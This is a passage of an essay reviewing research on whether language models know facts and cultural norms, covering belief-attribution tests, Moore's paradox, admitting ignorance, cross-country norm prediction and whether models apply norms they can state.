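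Suzgun, Gur and colleagues introduced the test, called KaBLE, in *Belief in the Machine* (2024). They put its 13,000 questions to 24 models. Some questions ask whether a statement is true. Others have the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?", where the correct answer is always yes, however absurd X may be. Accuracy on these first-person questions fell sharply when X was false, according to the abstract of their later paper, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025). GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 64.4%, and that of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, fell from over 90% to 14.4%.

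The models did much better when the believer was someone other than the user. According to the publisher's press release, Scimex's *Large language models still struggle to tell fact from opinion*, models released from May 2024 onwards lost only 1.6% in accuracy on questions such as whether Mary believes something. The release also reports that the models tended to correct the user's mistake instead of acknowledging the belief. A person whose friend says "I believe the Earth is flat" and then asks "Do I believe that?" may also correct the claim instead of answering the question. The models' behavior looks more like a habit from posttraining, in which people reward a model for correcting users, than ignorance of what a belief is.

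A later study supports this reading to some extent. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase* (2026) repeated the first-person questions on ten models with other verbs in place of "believe", such as "suppose". The gap in accuracy between true and false claims depended heavily on the verb, ranging from 50 points in favour of the true ones to 14 points in favour of the false ones. This may not count in the models' favour, because a speaker with a firm concept of belief should get these questions right whichever verb they contain. But people are sensitive to such verbs too. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, a study of 41 models with public weights, found that both people and models were more likely to attribute a false belief to a character when the story used the word "thinks" than when it implied the belief by describing where he looks.

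In Suzgun and colleagues' study, the newer models judged true statements correctly 91.1% of the time and false ones 91.5% of the time, compared with 84.8% and 71.5% for the older models. These results attracted the least attention, but they are the study's most relevant to whether models know scientific facts. The models' difficulty with "I believe" gives little support to the claim that they know nothing. It matters more to philosophers such as Sosa, who reserve the higher grade of knowledge for those who can judge how likely they are to be right.

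### Saying what one does not believe

In 1942 the philosopher G. E. Moore discussed sentences like "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is". Both halves can be true at once, since it often rains without our knowing, but nobody can sensibly say the sentence. The usual explanation is that asserting something presents the speaker as believing it. A system that understood assertion should therefore treat the sentence as odd only when the speaker is asserting it.

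In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models, eleven from the Qwen3.5, K2-Horizon and Gemma 4 families and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5. They wrote sentences such as "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that" about 200 everyday situations, and asked the models whether what the speaker, Robin, said made sense. Overall, the models accepted these sentences less often than ordinary ones but more often than flat contradictions, as people do. Rewording the sentences didn't increase acceptance. But when Robin was reading "The side gate is closed" from a worksheet and adding her own comment, acceptance rose by an average of 53 percentage points with reasoning turned on and 40 with it off. Acceptance of ordinary sentences rose much less.

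The results so far suggest that the models understand assertion well. Zheng and colleagues then asked what Robin could say in various situations and, separately, what situation she might be in, given what she had said. A listener who works out what a speaker means should give matching answers to the two questions, but the models did not. For example, when Robin had evidence that the gate was closed but believed that it was open, the models answered that she would say it was open. Yet when given the odd sentence, they answered that she might be in this same situation. The mismatches became more frequent with reasoning turned on. Haiku and the Qwen models also mentioned Moore by name in more than 89% of their written reasoning. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models had learned the paradox as a fact about sentences instead of working out what a speaker is committed to.

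This is a reasonable conclusion, though the mismatch is weaker evidence for it than the mentions of Moore. In Zheng and colleagues' analysis, a person whose evidence and belief conflict is one of the few who can properly say the odd sentence. The models were therefore right about that as listeners and went wrong only when they decided what Robin would say. People might also contradict themselves if asked the two questions separately. If the conclusion is right, the models are in the same position with the rules of assertion as the anthropologist is with the gift custom. They can report the rule and apply it to a case, which is some evidence of propositional knowledge. Schlangen would add that this is not yet taking part in the practice of asserting, and these results don't contradict him.

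### Admitting ignorance

Quattrociocchi and colleagues regard a model's "I'm not sure" as only more text. Researchers can measure whether a model writes it at the right moments. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026) put together 3,000 questions that a model should find very hard or impossible to answer. Some are about things that do not exist or about events after the model's training text ended. Others ask for extremely obscure facts or for a detail missing from a document in the prompt.

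They scored models in three ways and combined the results. The first score is the share of questions on which the model declines to answer or hedges. The second is the share on which it makes no unhedged false claim. If a model declines or hedges on 60 of 100 questions, answers 10 correctly and gets 30 wrong, it scores 0.60 on the first measure and 0.70 on the second. The third score compares the model's stated confidence with how often it is right, counting only the questions it answered.

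Across the 14 models in the main analysis, the combined score ranged from 0.31 to 0.81. Nearly all the models could find information in a document when it was there, so poor reading alone does not explain the low scores. Models that showed more restraint did not reliably have more accurate confidence, but 14 models are too few to be sure. Şenol and colleagues excluded any answer the model gave after reasoning, so the results may not apply to the leading assistants of 2026 with reasoning turned on.

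The measure favours caution. A model that declined every question would get full marks on the first two scores, while one that correctly stated an obscure fact would lose marks on the first. The results therefore need to be read alongside a test of what the model can answer. Still, such a wide range would be hard to explain if models invented answers simply because they predict text, so training must account for much of the difference. Şenol and colleagues cite research showing that most tests give no marks for either "I don't know" or a wrong answer, so a model trained to do well on them learns to guess.

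Someone who fails to admit ignorance of one subject may still know another. A geographer who makes up capitals for countries he has never heard of still knows that the capital of France is Paris. But his confident tone is no longer evidence of what he knows, so a listener who hasn't heard of those countries can't tell which of his answers to believe.

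## How accurately models report cultural norms

Researchers can check what a language model says about local customs by comparing its answers with surveys of the people who live there. Models predict quite closely how Americans will judge ordinary behaviour, but they are much worse at estimating how such judgements differ between countries.

### Predicting what Americans find appropriate

In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations to make 555 scenarios, such as crying on a bus or laughing at a job interview. They used ratings from 555 people in the United States, who had each rated 50 of the scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). They asked four models to estimate the average rating Americans would give each scenario. They asked each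 model every question five times and averaged its answers.

Estimates from OpenAI's GPT-4.5 accounted for 89% of the variation in the averages. They were off by 0.68 points on average, a smaller error than that of any of the 555 people's own ratings. The models could answer in decimals while people had to choose whole numbers, so a fairer comparison rounds the models' estimates. With rounding, GPT-4.5 was more accurate than 553 of the 555 people. Gemini 2.5 Pro was more accurate than 98.7% of them, GPT-5 than 97.8%, and Claude Sonnet 4 than 96.0%.

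Beating every member of a group at this task is easier than it sounds. In the following invented example, four people rate three things a host might do with a present, and a model predicts the average.

| What the host does | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Dan | Group average | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens it at once | 1 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Puts it aside unopened | 9 | 7 | 8 | 4 | 7 | 6 |
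| Asks what is in it | 4 | 2 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Average distance from the group average | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.67 | | 1 |

The model is wrong by a full point every time, yet it predicts the average opinion better than any of the four people. Each person has at least one opinion far from the others', and these differences cancel out in the average. A predictor that avoids extreme answers therefore tends to do better than the people whose opinions are averaged.

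Ana may know exactly how relaxed her neighbours are and still give strict ratings, because the survey asked for her own judgement. The model had to predict the average rating, so her answers don't show that she knows the custom less well than it does. Strimling and colleagues reply that when people rate how appropriate something is, they are mostly reporting what they take the shared standard to be. That seems plausible for laughing at a job interview, but less so for behaviour that people disagree about. They accept that a future study should ask people to predict the averages too. Until someone does this, the percentages don't show that models know American norms better than Americans do.

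The accuracy of the models' predictions is better evidence of knowledge than the fact that they outperformed individual people, because a model that gave the same middling number for everything would account for none of the variation. The models are also unlikely to have memorised the answers, since few people can have written about doing a jigsaw puzzle in a lift, one of the scenarios. Cappelen and Dever accept this kind of reliable performance on varied questions as evidence of knowledge. If this is knowledge, it is knowledge of a fact about a population, like an anthropologist's.

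The models also made some large mistakes. People gave reading in church an average rating of 6.4, but GPT-4.5 predicted 2.7, and Claude and Gemini also predicted too low a rating. People probably had hymn books and scripture in mind, while the models' predictions probably fit reading a novel. All four models overestimated how acceptable it is to kiss at the cinema, perhaps because films and novels make it look more acceptable than it is. They all underestimated how acceptable it is to mumble there, although mumbling disturbs others less than talking normally.

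When one model rated a scenario too high or too low, the others tended to make the same mistake, with correlations between their errors ranging from 0.29 to 0.60. Errors in the survey averages would produce some of this agreement, because the researchers compared every model with the same averages, but those errors were too small to explain most of it. Strimling and colleagues suggest that some social understanding may need more than patterns in text. The church example seems to be weak evidence for this, since a model could easily have read that congregations sing from hymn books. The model may have misunderstood the very short description, and a longer question would clear that up.

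### How norms differ between societies

In an early study, *Knowledge of cultural moral norms in large language models* (2023), Ramezani and Xu examined how well English-language models represented differences between countries on contested moral issues such as divorce and homosexuality. Everyday norms are far more numerous than these issues, and most are less contentious.

Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, who also worked on the American study, tested models' knowledge of everyday norms on a much larger scale in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*. In the survey they used, more than 25,000 people in 90 societies rated 15 behaviours in each of 10 situations, on a scale from −2.5 to +2.5. They asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate each society's average rating for each of the 150 scenarios.

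Within a given society, the models' estimates for the 150 scenarios still matched the survey well, with an average correlation of 0.83 to 0.87. The models were much worse at telling which societies found a given scenario more acceptable, with an average correlation of only 0.23 to 0.33. Random error in the survey explains little of this low correlation, because even perfect estimates would have reached about 0.90.

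A second invented example shows how both results can be true of the same model. The numbers are average ratings of three things people do on a bus in countries A, B and C.

| Behaviour | A, survey | B, survey | C, survey | A, model | B, model | C, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talking | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| Eating | 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Shouting | −2.0 | −1.4 | −1.7 | −1.8 | −1.8 | −1.9 |

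The model correctly ranks talking above eating and eating above shouting in every country. But people in B accept eating on the bus more readily than people in C, and the model gives the same number for both. It still looks accurate within each country because ratings of talking and shouting are about three or four points apart everywhere, while ratings of the same behaviour differ between countries by little more than a point at most. A program that used only the world average for each behaviour would look just as accurate.

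Like the invented model, the real models made the countries look too similar. The spread of their estimates between societies was on average 43% to 49% of the spread in the survey, or 47% to 54% after correcting for random survey error. Eriksson and colleagues first noticed this with GPT-5 and then preregistered it as a prediction for the other three models, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one model.

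Compared with individual people, the models did far worse in this study than in the American one. In a typical society, GPT-5's estimates were closer to the society's averages than those of 55% of respondents, but this figure ranged from 5% to 94% across societies. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with estimates closer than those of 82% of respondents on average. The comparison between the two studies is rough because their scenarios and rating scales differed. All four models overestimated how strict people were, which lowered these percentages.

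#### Which norms and which regions

The models were much better on some behaviours than on others. For GPT-5, the average correlation across societies was 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but only 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. The models tended to do well on behaviours that people object to as vulgar, possibly because people write more about differences of this kind. A visitor who sees couples kissing in a park may mention it in a travel blog, but hardly anyone writes about where the locals read newspapers. If this explanation is right, the gift custom should be among the easier ones, since etiquette guides give a lot of advice about presents. The explanation is tentative, however, because the survey covered only 15 behaviours.

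Accuracy within societies also varied by region. The average correlation was 0.86 to 0.91 in the West (which here includes all of Europe), almost the same in Latin America, 0.81 to 0.86 in Asia, and 0.76 to 0.79 in Africa. Another analysis in the same study makes it doubtful that the models know more about Western countries. It measured how well they reproduced each society's departures from the world average, on a scale where 1 would be full recovery. The West scored only 0.18 to 0.29, while Asia scored highest in all four models, at 0.26 to 0.44. The correlations for Western countries may be high mainly because people there rate behaviours more predictably, with larger differences between acceptable and unacceptable ones.

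When the researchers named no society, three models gave answers closest to those they gave for the United States, and Claude gave answers closest to those it gave for Australia. The answers were not especially close to Americans' own survey answers. A user who doesn't name a country will therefore probably get the model's version of an English-speaking country's norms.

Eriksson and colleagues also asked the models to estimate ratings from twenty years earlier and compared the results with a survey from 2000 to 2003. For the scenarios whose ratings had changed, always guessing that people had become more permissive would have been right 56% of the time. Gemini was right 65% of the time, but the other three models were right only 46% to 52% of the time. The two surveys had different respondents, so some of the measured change may not be real. Still, the result gives little reason to expect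 that a model can tell when a country has dropped an old custom.

### Asking in the local language

People in Japan mostly discuss Japanese customs in Japanese, so a question in Japanese might get a better answer than the same question in English. Eriksson and colleagues repeated some of their questions for 16 societies in the language of the local survey. The estimates improved slightly. The average correlation across societies rose by 0.04 to 0.12, and the estimated differences between societies grew but remained smaller than in the survey.

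Larger differences between countries are not necessarily more accurate. A model that tends to give higher numbers in Turkish than in German will make Turkey and Germany look further apart when each question is in the local language, whatever the model has learned about the two countries. The researchers tested this by asking about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in all four languages. In two of the models, the extra variation matched the survey better than the English answers did, but in the other two it did not. Algeria and Saudi Arabia allowed a cleaner test because people in both countries had answered the same Arabic questionnaire. None of the models reproduced the differences between the two countries in either English or Arabic.

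Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, argue that comparisons like these mix up two effects. A model may find local knowledge more easily in the local language but also understand that language less well than English, and the second effect can hide the first. They tested 79 models on multiple-choice questions in 13 languages, including Greek, Hindi and Telugu. Some questions, mostly from regional exams, required local knowledge, while others did not depend on any culture. They asked both kinds in the local language and in English.

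To compare questions of unequal difficulty, they used a standard model from educational testing, in which the chance of a correct answer depends on the difference between ability θ and difficulty b:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

They estimated each language model's ability separately for the two kinds of question and the two languages. The general questions show how much the model loses by working in the local language. Subtracting that from the result for local questions should leave the advantage in access to local knowledge:

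knowledge advantage = (θ local questions, local language − θ local questions, English) − (θ general questions, local language − θ general questions, English)

For example, in Telugu and Nepali, the languages with the fewest training resources, the models did a little worse than in English on local questions (an average difference of −0.27) and much worse on general questions (−1.22). The knowledge advantage is therefore −0.27 − (−1.22), or 0.95. In terms of probability, a model with an even chance of answering a question correctly in English would have about a 23% chance in these languages if the question were general and about a 43% chance if it were local.

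Zhang and colleagues found a positive knowledge advantage in 98% of the model-language pairs in their main results, which cover only some of the models. The advantage tended to be larger when the model came from the region in question, as with Chinese models on Chinese questions. The leading commercial models they tested, whose performance drops least outside English, usually answered local questions better in the local language than in English, even without the correction.

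Translation could also explain at least part of this advantage. The general questions came from a collection translated from English, while the local questions were written in the local language and the researchers had them translated into English. If translation makes a question harder, or if a model has already seen the original on the internet, the model will do better on each kind of question in its original language, and the calculation will show an advantage that doesn't come from local knowledge. Native speakers checked the English translations and removed poor ones, which reduces the first problem but not the second.

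The study also covers exam-style facts, which somebody has usually written down, so its results do not establish that the local language gives better access to customs that local people leave unstated. The small improvement in Eriksson and colleagues' study suggests that any such benefit for everyday norms is modest.

How accurately models answer factual questions can also depend on the language. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (Mosolova and Seddah, 2026) tested 30 models on the same 3,300 quiz questions in six European languages, and average accuracy ranged from 45% in Dutch to 51% in English and French. Testing a model in one language therefore doesn't fully show which norms or facts it can report in another.

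Naming the country in a prompt may help a model report its norms more than writing in the local language does. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models often fail to use what they have learned about a culture unless the prompt mentions it. The difference was more than 10% in most of the models tested. The paper also describes changes to a model's internal activity that push its answers towards a particular culture, and these worked across languages and tasks. This suggests that at least some cultural knowledge is not tied to one language, even if it is easier to reach in some languages than in others.

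### How facts about cultures fit together

Someone who knows a region well can often make a sensible guess about a country she has never visited, because she knows which of its neighbours it resembles. Saha and colleagues argued that models need this general grasp of how practices vary, and noted that nobody knew whether existing tests could measure it. *Measuring Meta-Cultural Competency*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, proposes a way to measure it. The paper compares eight models with human data on nine subjects, including food, religion, holidays and currency, across 170 countries.

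MBZUAI's *Why every language model struggles with the same culture questions* (2026) is the fullest public account of the method. The researchers ask a model the same question about every country and record the probability it gives each answer. They then calculate how similar each pair of countries is, which produces a kind of map. One measure counts the distinct patterns in the map, and another shows how far countries share them. Currency has many patterns and little sharing. Religion has a few dominant patterns that divide countries into blocs. Food also has many patterns, but neighbouring countries should form clusters because they share ingredients and ways of cooking.

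The models missed these clusters. MBZUAI reports that all eight treated food, like currency, as specific to each country. This seems to contradict its remark that GPT-2, a small model from 2019, treated all countries as alike on every subject, unless GPT-2 was not one of the eight. The researchers think that models have learned national dishes as separate labels. Larger models still had the problem, and a Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored better than one with 70 billion. The study did not include the largest commercial systems.

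The human standard for this test is weaker than a survey of what people do. Eighty people from 16 regions of the world ranked the nine subjects by how much they expected the answers to vary between countries. Their expectations about 170 countries can be wrong. The ranking also can't show whether countries form clusters, since answers can vary a great deal with or without them. They too put national dishes near currency, at the country-specific end of the list. Cuisines probably do overlap, as many countries around the eastern Mediterranean claim baklava, but the ranking isn't evidence of this.

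An experiment gives the measure some independent support. Six models recommended recipes to simulated users modelled on the breakfast habits of ten volunteers. Across 1,200 conversations, the Llama models, which had scored well on the measure, asked better questions and suggested more suitable recipes. The Gemma models did worse, although they had done well on older tests of facts. A language model judged the conversations, and seven of the volunteers broadly agreed with its rankings, though they found the recipes repetitive and full of clichés.

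If models do learn cultural facts as separate labels, this could help explain why they are poor at estimating differences in everyday norms. A model that had read little about one country could not use what it had learned about similar ones. But nobody has tested this connection, and results on the nine subjects are little evidence about manners.

### What a survey average can stand for

Most of these results treat survey averages as the right answers, so their reliability depends on the surveys. The survey of 90 societies did not use representative samples. In the average society, about 70% of respondents were students, and the average age was 28. To check whether this explained the models' poor results, the researchers asked GPT-5 to estimate the ratings of university students in particular. Its average correlation with the students' answers was 0.30, hardly better than the 0.28 it reached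 with the general question. The survey's results on belief in God and some other values also matched those of representative surveys fairly well. The choice of respondents is therefore unlikely to account for most of the models' errors, though it may account for some.

People in some countries may also choose the extreme numbers on a rating scale more readily than people in others, so their average ratings could differ even where their norms are the same. The true differences between societies could then be smaller than the survey suggests, and the models' estimates could be less wrong than they appear. This would not account for the models' apparent errors on Algeria and Saudi Arabia unless people in those two countries also use the scale differently.

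An average also hides disagreement. If half the people in a country rate opening a present at once +2 and the other half rate it −2, the average is 0, the same as if everyone had rated it 0. In *Carefully Considering Culture*, Pothugunta and Lalor (2026) use cultural consensus theory, a method from anthropology for working out whether a group shares one set of answers by looking at who agrees with whom. They applied it to ten countries' responses to the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and values. For comparison, they gave ten models six prompts each per country, which produced 60 sets of answers for each country. The models' answers often showed either too little agreement or far too much.

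It is not obvious that 60 sets of answers from models should resemble those of 60 people, though. A model might have learned that a country is divided and still give the majority view each time someone asks it for a single answer. To find out whether it has learned this, researchers would have to ask it how opinions there are distributed.

Even a perfect average of people's views on what is appropriate might not reveal the norm, if Bicchieri is right that norms depend on what people expect of one another. For example, hosts might wait to open presents only because each wrongly believes that the others would disapprove of opening them at once. An anonymous survey might then show that people find opening them at once acceptable. If a model were graded against that survey, the answer that hosts there wait would be marked wrong, although it would be the right answer for a visitor.

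## Whether models use the norms they can state

A language model may correctly state that hosts in a country wait to open presents, yet plan a birthday party there with half an hour set aside for unwrapping. In several studies from 2026, models were generally better at stating customs than at following them when a task called for it. The size of the gap depends on the task, and some of it comes from how the researchers scored the answers.

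### Judging a scene by three norms at once

*CultureForest* has 5,378 questions about 53 countries and regions, each built on three norms from the Cultural Atlas, a website that describes customs country by country. In one question, a young Afghan man at a family engagement party wants to greet a female cousin. Under these norms, he should use his right hand, avoid touching her in this company, and never wink at a woman. Offering his left hand, shaking with his right hand and touching her shoulder, or smiling and winking would each break one of the norms. The correct greeting is to stop at a distance, put his right hand on his chest and smile.

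To count as having a norm, a model had to call it true and, in a separate prompt, call a contradictory version false. A model that agrees with everything fails this test, but one that guesses at random on each statement passes a quarter of the time. A model that can tell the statements conflict but guesses which is true passes half the time.

The researchers counted a model as having the knowledge for a question if it passed on at least two of the three norms. If the chance of passing on one norm is p, the chance of this is:

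3p²(1 − p) + p³

This is about 16% when p is a quarter and 50% when p is a half, so a model that knew none of the norms would still pass the test on many questions and be counted as having the knowledge. The smallest models tested, from the Qwen3.5 family, did hardly any better on the questions where they passed. *CultureForest* concludes that they had the knowledge but couldn't use it, though guessing would produce the same result. Models with at least 4 billion parameters did clearly better on the questions where they passed, which guessing alone can't explain.

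Leading models picked the best of four behaviours more than 91% of the time. When they had to judge each behaviour separately, and got credit only if all four judgements were right, they scored between 25% and 53%. The all-or-nothing scoring exaggerates the drop. A model that judged 85% of single behaviours correctly would get all four right only about 52% of the time (0.85⁴) if its mistakes were independent.

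Some failures were probably due to ignorance, even on questions for which a model counted as having the knowledge. A model that had the norms about hands and touching but not the one about winking would treat the wink as acceptable and answer incorrectly. In another experiment, the researchers avoided this problem by putting all three norms in the prompt. Every model improved, but the benefit stopped growing in the larger models, and the researchers concluded that the main remaining obstacle was using the norms. Part of that obstacle may have been understanding the scenes, since the researchers had added irrelevant details and made the wording of the options less revealing.

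With no options to choose from, the leading models recommended breaking a norm less than 1% of the time. But on the strictest norms, 29% to 47% of their answers lost marks for being neutral, meaning they neither followed nor broke the norm. That seems harsh, because someone who advises the young man to put his hand on his chest and smile doesn't need to mention winking.

### Answering in the user's own units

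In *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026) tested whether models use the right units of measurement and currencies for a user's country. These are simpler than norms because each country has a standard. The researchers had a model write conversations in which a user from one of ten countries gives clues about where they live. A French user might mention buying a thermometer from the retailer Fnac, then ask what temperature a thermometer in a picture shows. The answer should be in Celsius for that user and in Fahrenheit for an American. The researchers scored only the unit, and separately asked the models where the user was from.

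Without any clues, the models almost never identified the country, but they chose a suitable unit 30% to 60% of the time. After one clue, they identified the country about 80% of the time, and after two they were nearly always right. Their choice of units improved much more slowly and still lagged after two clues. The gap narrowed for every model except Llama 3.2 when the user said outright where they were from. Prompting the models to work out the user's background before answering closed the gap for the best ones, but smaller models still had trouble.

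If a model gets the unit right after an instruction that doesn't mention units, it presumably already had the facts it needed. Miao and colleagues think models store such facts in isolation and fail to connect them. Consistent with this, when models without clues guessed a country at all, they most often guessed the United States, yet they mostly answered in metric units.

Developers might also have trained an assistant not to assume a user's culture, with good reason, since a user called Wei may have lived in Ohio all his life. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that too much tailoring can reinforce stereotypes, and they chose units partly because these are relatively safe to adapt. Such training can't be the whole explanation, because they told the models to suit their answers to the user's cultural background. But they also required one number with one unit, which ruled out giving the temperature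 in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, as a careful assistant would if it wasn't sure.

People made the same kind of mistake. The researchers asked people who had lived in each country for at least five years to play the part of the chatbot. These participants used the right units 91% of the time for users from that country, but only 75% of the time for the American users mixed in. Many of those who got the American conversations wrong must have known that Americans pay in dollars and measure rooms in feet.

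A norm can also be relevant to a question that doesn't mention it. *NORMCRAFT* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for sunscreen advice in a place with expectations about clothing. On one set of questions, a small Qwen model included a relevant norm in 52% of its answers. This rose to 73% when a larger model first wrote down the norms that applied, and to 77% when the larger model had been trained to do this. But the small model may have learned those norms from the larger one. When the small model wrote out its own reasoning before answering, the figure rose only to 58%, and on another set of questions it fell from 81% to 77%. These results are therefore only weak evidence that the small model already knew the norms. Its leaving them out isn't good evidence that it didn't know them either, since someone who asks about sunscreen may not want advice on what to wear.

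### When the prompt misstates the custom

*The Culture Within* tests models on 9,261 scenarios covering 75 countries. One uses the gift custom in Indonesia. A guest at a birthday party hands the host a wrapped present, and the model has to say what the host should do. According to the Cultural Atlas, the source of all the paper's norms, the host should set the present aside. The researchers tested Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3.5-27B, both by offering two options and by asking for advice in the model's own words. Two other models judged the advice, and human raters agreed with each of them about 86% of the time.

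When the prompt named only the country, the models chose the right option 76% to 87% of the time, but the advice they wrote themselves fitted the custom only 58% to 75% of the time. Choosing is easier partly because the options reveal a lot about the answer. The models picked the right one at least 70% of the time without being told the country. When the prompt also stated the real custom, their advice fitted it at least 93% of the time. These models can therefore apply a single norm when the prompt states it, which suggests that the difficulty in *CultureForest* lay in combining several norms or in interpreting complicated scenes.

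The researchers then named the country but stated the opposite of its custom, in this case "Gifts are opened immediately upon receiving." The share of advice that fitted the real custom fell from 58% to 18% for Llama, from 63% to 16% for Gemma and from 75% to 43% for Qwen. Even on questions they had answered correctly when given only the country, the models gave the right answer again only 26%, 24% and 52% of the time.

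Suppose a prompt includes a false sentence about Indonesian gift-giving, and Gemma tells an Indonesian host to open the present at once. Gemma could give this advice either because it never learned the custom or because it learned it but followed the prompt. Asking again without the false sentence helps distinguish these cases, but the model could then be right through luck or general knowledge of manners. A correct answer also wouldn't show whether the information about Indonesia is still available when the model processes the false sentence.

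To find out, the researchers blocked the models' attention, the mechanism that draws information from earlier text, so that they could not use the false sentence while writing their answers. In a sample of questions that each model had answered correctly when given only the country, this raised the share of right answers from 26% to 89% for Llama and from 18% to 86% for Gemma. On questions that each model had got wrong, the share rose only from 7% to 14% for Llama and from 7% to 26% for Gemma. Blocking the sentence therefore mostly restored answers that the models could already give. The researchers could not use this method on Qwen because of its design, but overwriting the model's internal trace of the sentence had a similar effect.

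Blocking the false sentence in every layer may be much like deleting it from the prompt, and the overall results were almost the same. Blocking it in a few middle layers also worked, which is stronger evidence. Blocking it in only four of Llama's 32 layers brought the model's share of right answers on the questions it knew to 66%, and Gemma reached 73% with a similarly narrow band. Both models still had access to the false sentence in their other layers, so the information about the country must have remained available alongside it.

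The models' internal activity also differed depending on whether the stated norm was true or false for the country. Using this difference to tell false norms from true ones gave scores of 0.69 for Llama, 0.67 for Gemma and 0.85 for Qwen, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. As with hidden knowledge of facts, a model can contain information that does not determine its answer.

Whether a model followed the false norm depended heavily on how the prompt presented it. The table shows the share of advice that still fitted the real custom for prompts that named the country.

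| How the prompt presented the false norm | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| As coming from a guide to local customs | 6.5% | 7.5% | 5.0% |
| As a plain statement after the country | 18.0% | 15.2% | 48.0% |
| As hearsay | 30.5% | 45.0% | 86.0% |
| As a plain statement before the country | 38.8% | 43.5% | 80.5% |
| With the user's own doubt added | 43.2% | 59.5% | 91.0% |

Trusting a guide to local customs more than hearsay is sensible, and a traveller who vaguely remembered the Indonesian custom might also defer to a guidebook. But putting the false norm before the country made the models 21 to 33 percentage points more likely to give the right advice, and the order of two sentences is no reason to change one's mind. Someone who knew the custom would probably also express surprise at the guidebook, but only 5% to 14% of the models' wrong answers included any expression of doubt.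 On Nozick's account, changing the answer when the custom has stayed the same counts against knowledge.

The researchers also trained two new versions of each model. They trained one only on good answers to questions that named a country. For the other, they added examples in which the prompt stated a norm, including false norms that the answer corrected. When the prompt gave only the country, which is the usual test of what a model knows about customs, both versions of Llama gave the right advice about 70% of the time. When the prompt contained a false norm, the first version gave the right advice only 6% of the time and the second 85%, so they differed greatly in whether they relied on what they knew. The second version did just as well on countries that the researchers had left out of its training.

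The extra training reduced how often Llama followed true norms, from 93% of the time in the original model to 87% in the second version. The researchers warn that a model trained this way may dismiss a user who describes a real custom of her own community. For example, it might dismiss an Indonesian who says her family has always opened presents at once.

### Learning which rules a group enforces

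The models could have learned the norms discussed so far from text. Wynn and colleagues study norms that a newcomer can learn only from how a group behaves. They describe norms as equilibria that groups maintain by penalising violations. In an equilibrium, nobody has a reason to change their behaviour as long as the others don't change theirs.

For example, suppose opening a present at once is worth 1 to a host, and a guest's disapproval would take away 5. If the chance that the guest disapproves is q, her expected loss from opening it is 5q, so she should wait whenever q is above 0.2. Hosts will therefore wait in a country where nearly everyone disapproves, and open presents at once where hardly anyone does. Either pattern can last if the guests' attitudes don't change. Wynn and colleagues cite research suggesting that a group can keep up almost any arbitrary rule in this way, so a newcomer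 has to learn the rules by noticing what other people penalise, because she can't work them out by asking which ones would be useful.

In an experiment with invented rules such as "brimble", following the rule gave the newcomer access to the others' reasoning, which helped it answer exam questions. The researchers tried four designs for the added component that edited the newcomer's messages. One compared messages that got replies with messages that got none, and another tracked what each member seemed to believe and enforce. There was some evidence that attending to penalties reduced the copying of harmless quirks, but the copying did not stop.

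In one trial, the group enforced only the use of a particular symbol. The component wrote a rule that also required a triangle and the words "side" and "velmish", all quirks of individual members. Here the model could not state the group's norm correctly, which is a different failure from following a false norm about Indonesia.

A person who joined such a group could drop one habit at a time and see whether the others stopped answering. The newcomer had less freedom because the researchers fixed how often it watched instead of taking part, and they left more flexible strategies to later work. So the results don't show that models can't learn norms by testing them. They suggest that current models, left to themselves, don't distinguish enough between what a group does and what it insists on.

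### From failing to apply a norm to not knowing it

A model's failure to apply a norm shows that it doesn't know the norm only if anything that knew it would have applied it in the same situation. People often fail to apply norms they know. The anthropologist, for example, starts opening her present at the party, perhaps out of habit. People also break norms because they disagree with them, because someone has told them to, or because they haven't noticed that the norm applies.

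The studies differ in how many of these explanations they leave open. The false sentence about Indonesia gives a model a reason to depart from what it has learned, and a question about sunscreen doesn't clearly call for mentioning clothing. A question about whether a greeting is appropriate is much more direct, especially with the relevant norms in the prompt, so fewer of these explanations could account for a wrong answer. But when the norms are in the prompt, a wrong answer can't show that the model didn't know them, and instead suggests that it lacks skill in applying them.

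In general, these failures are clearer evidence that a model doesn't know how to follow a norm than that it doesn't know a group has the norm. They are still imperfect evidence about knowing how, because someone can have a skill and not use it. A model that gets the units right once the prompt tells it to consider the user's background has at least part of the skill. It is like a learner driver who checks her mirror whenever the instructor reminds her. She knows she should check it and is able to, but she doesn't fully know how to drive, because much of driving well is doing such things without a reminder.

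Some philosophers hold the view Ryle rejected, that knowing how to do something consists in knowing facts. They could say that the learner doesn't know a certain fact, perhaps that this is a moment to check the mirror. Similarly, a model that schedules half an hour for unwrapping might know the gift custom but not know that it applies to the schedule. On this view, the failure does show that the model is missing a fact, but not the custom itself.

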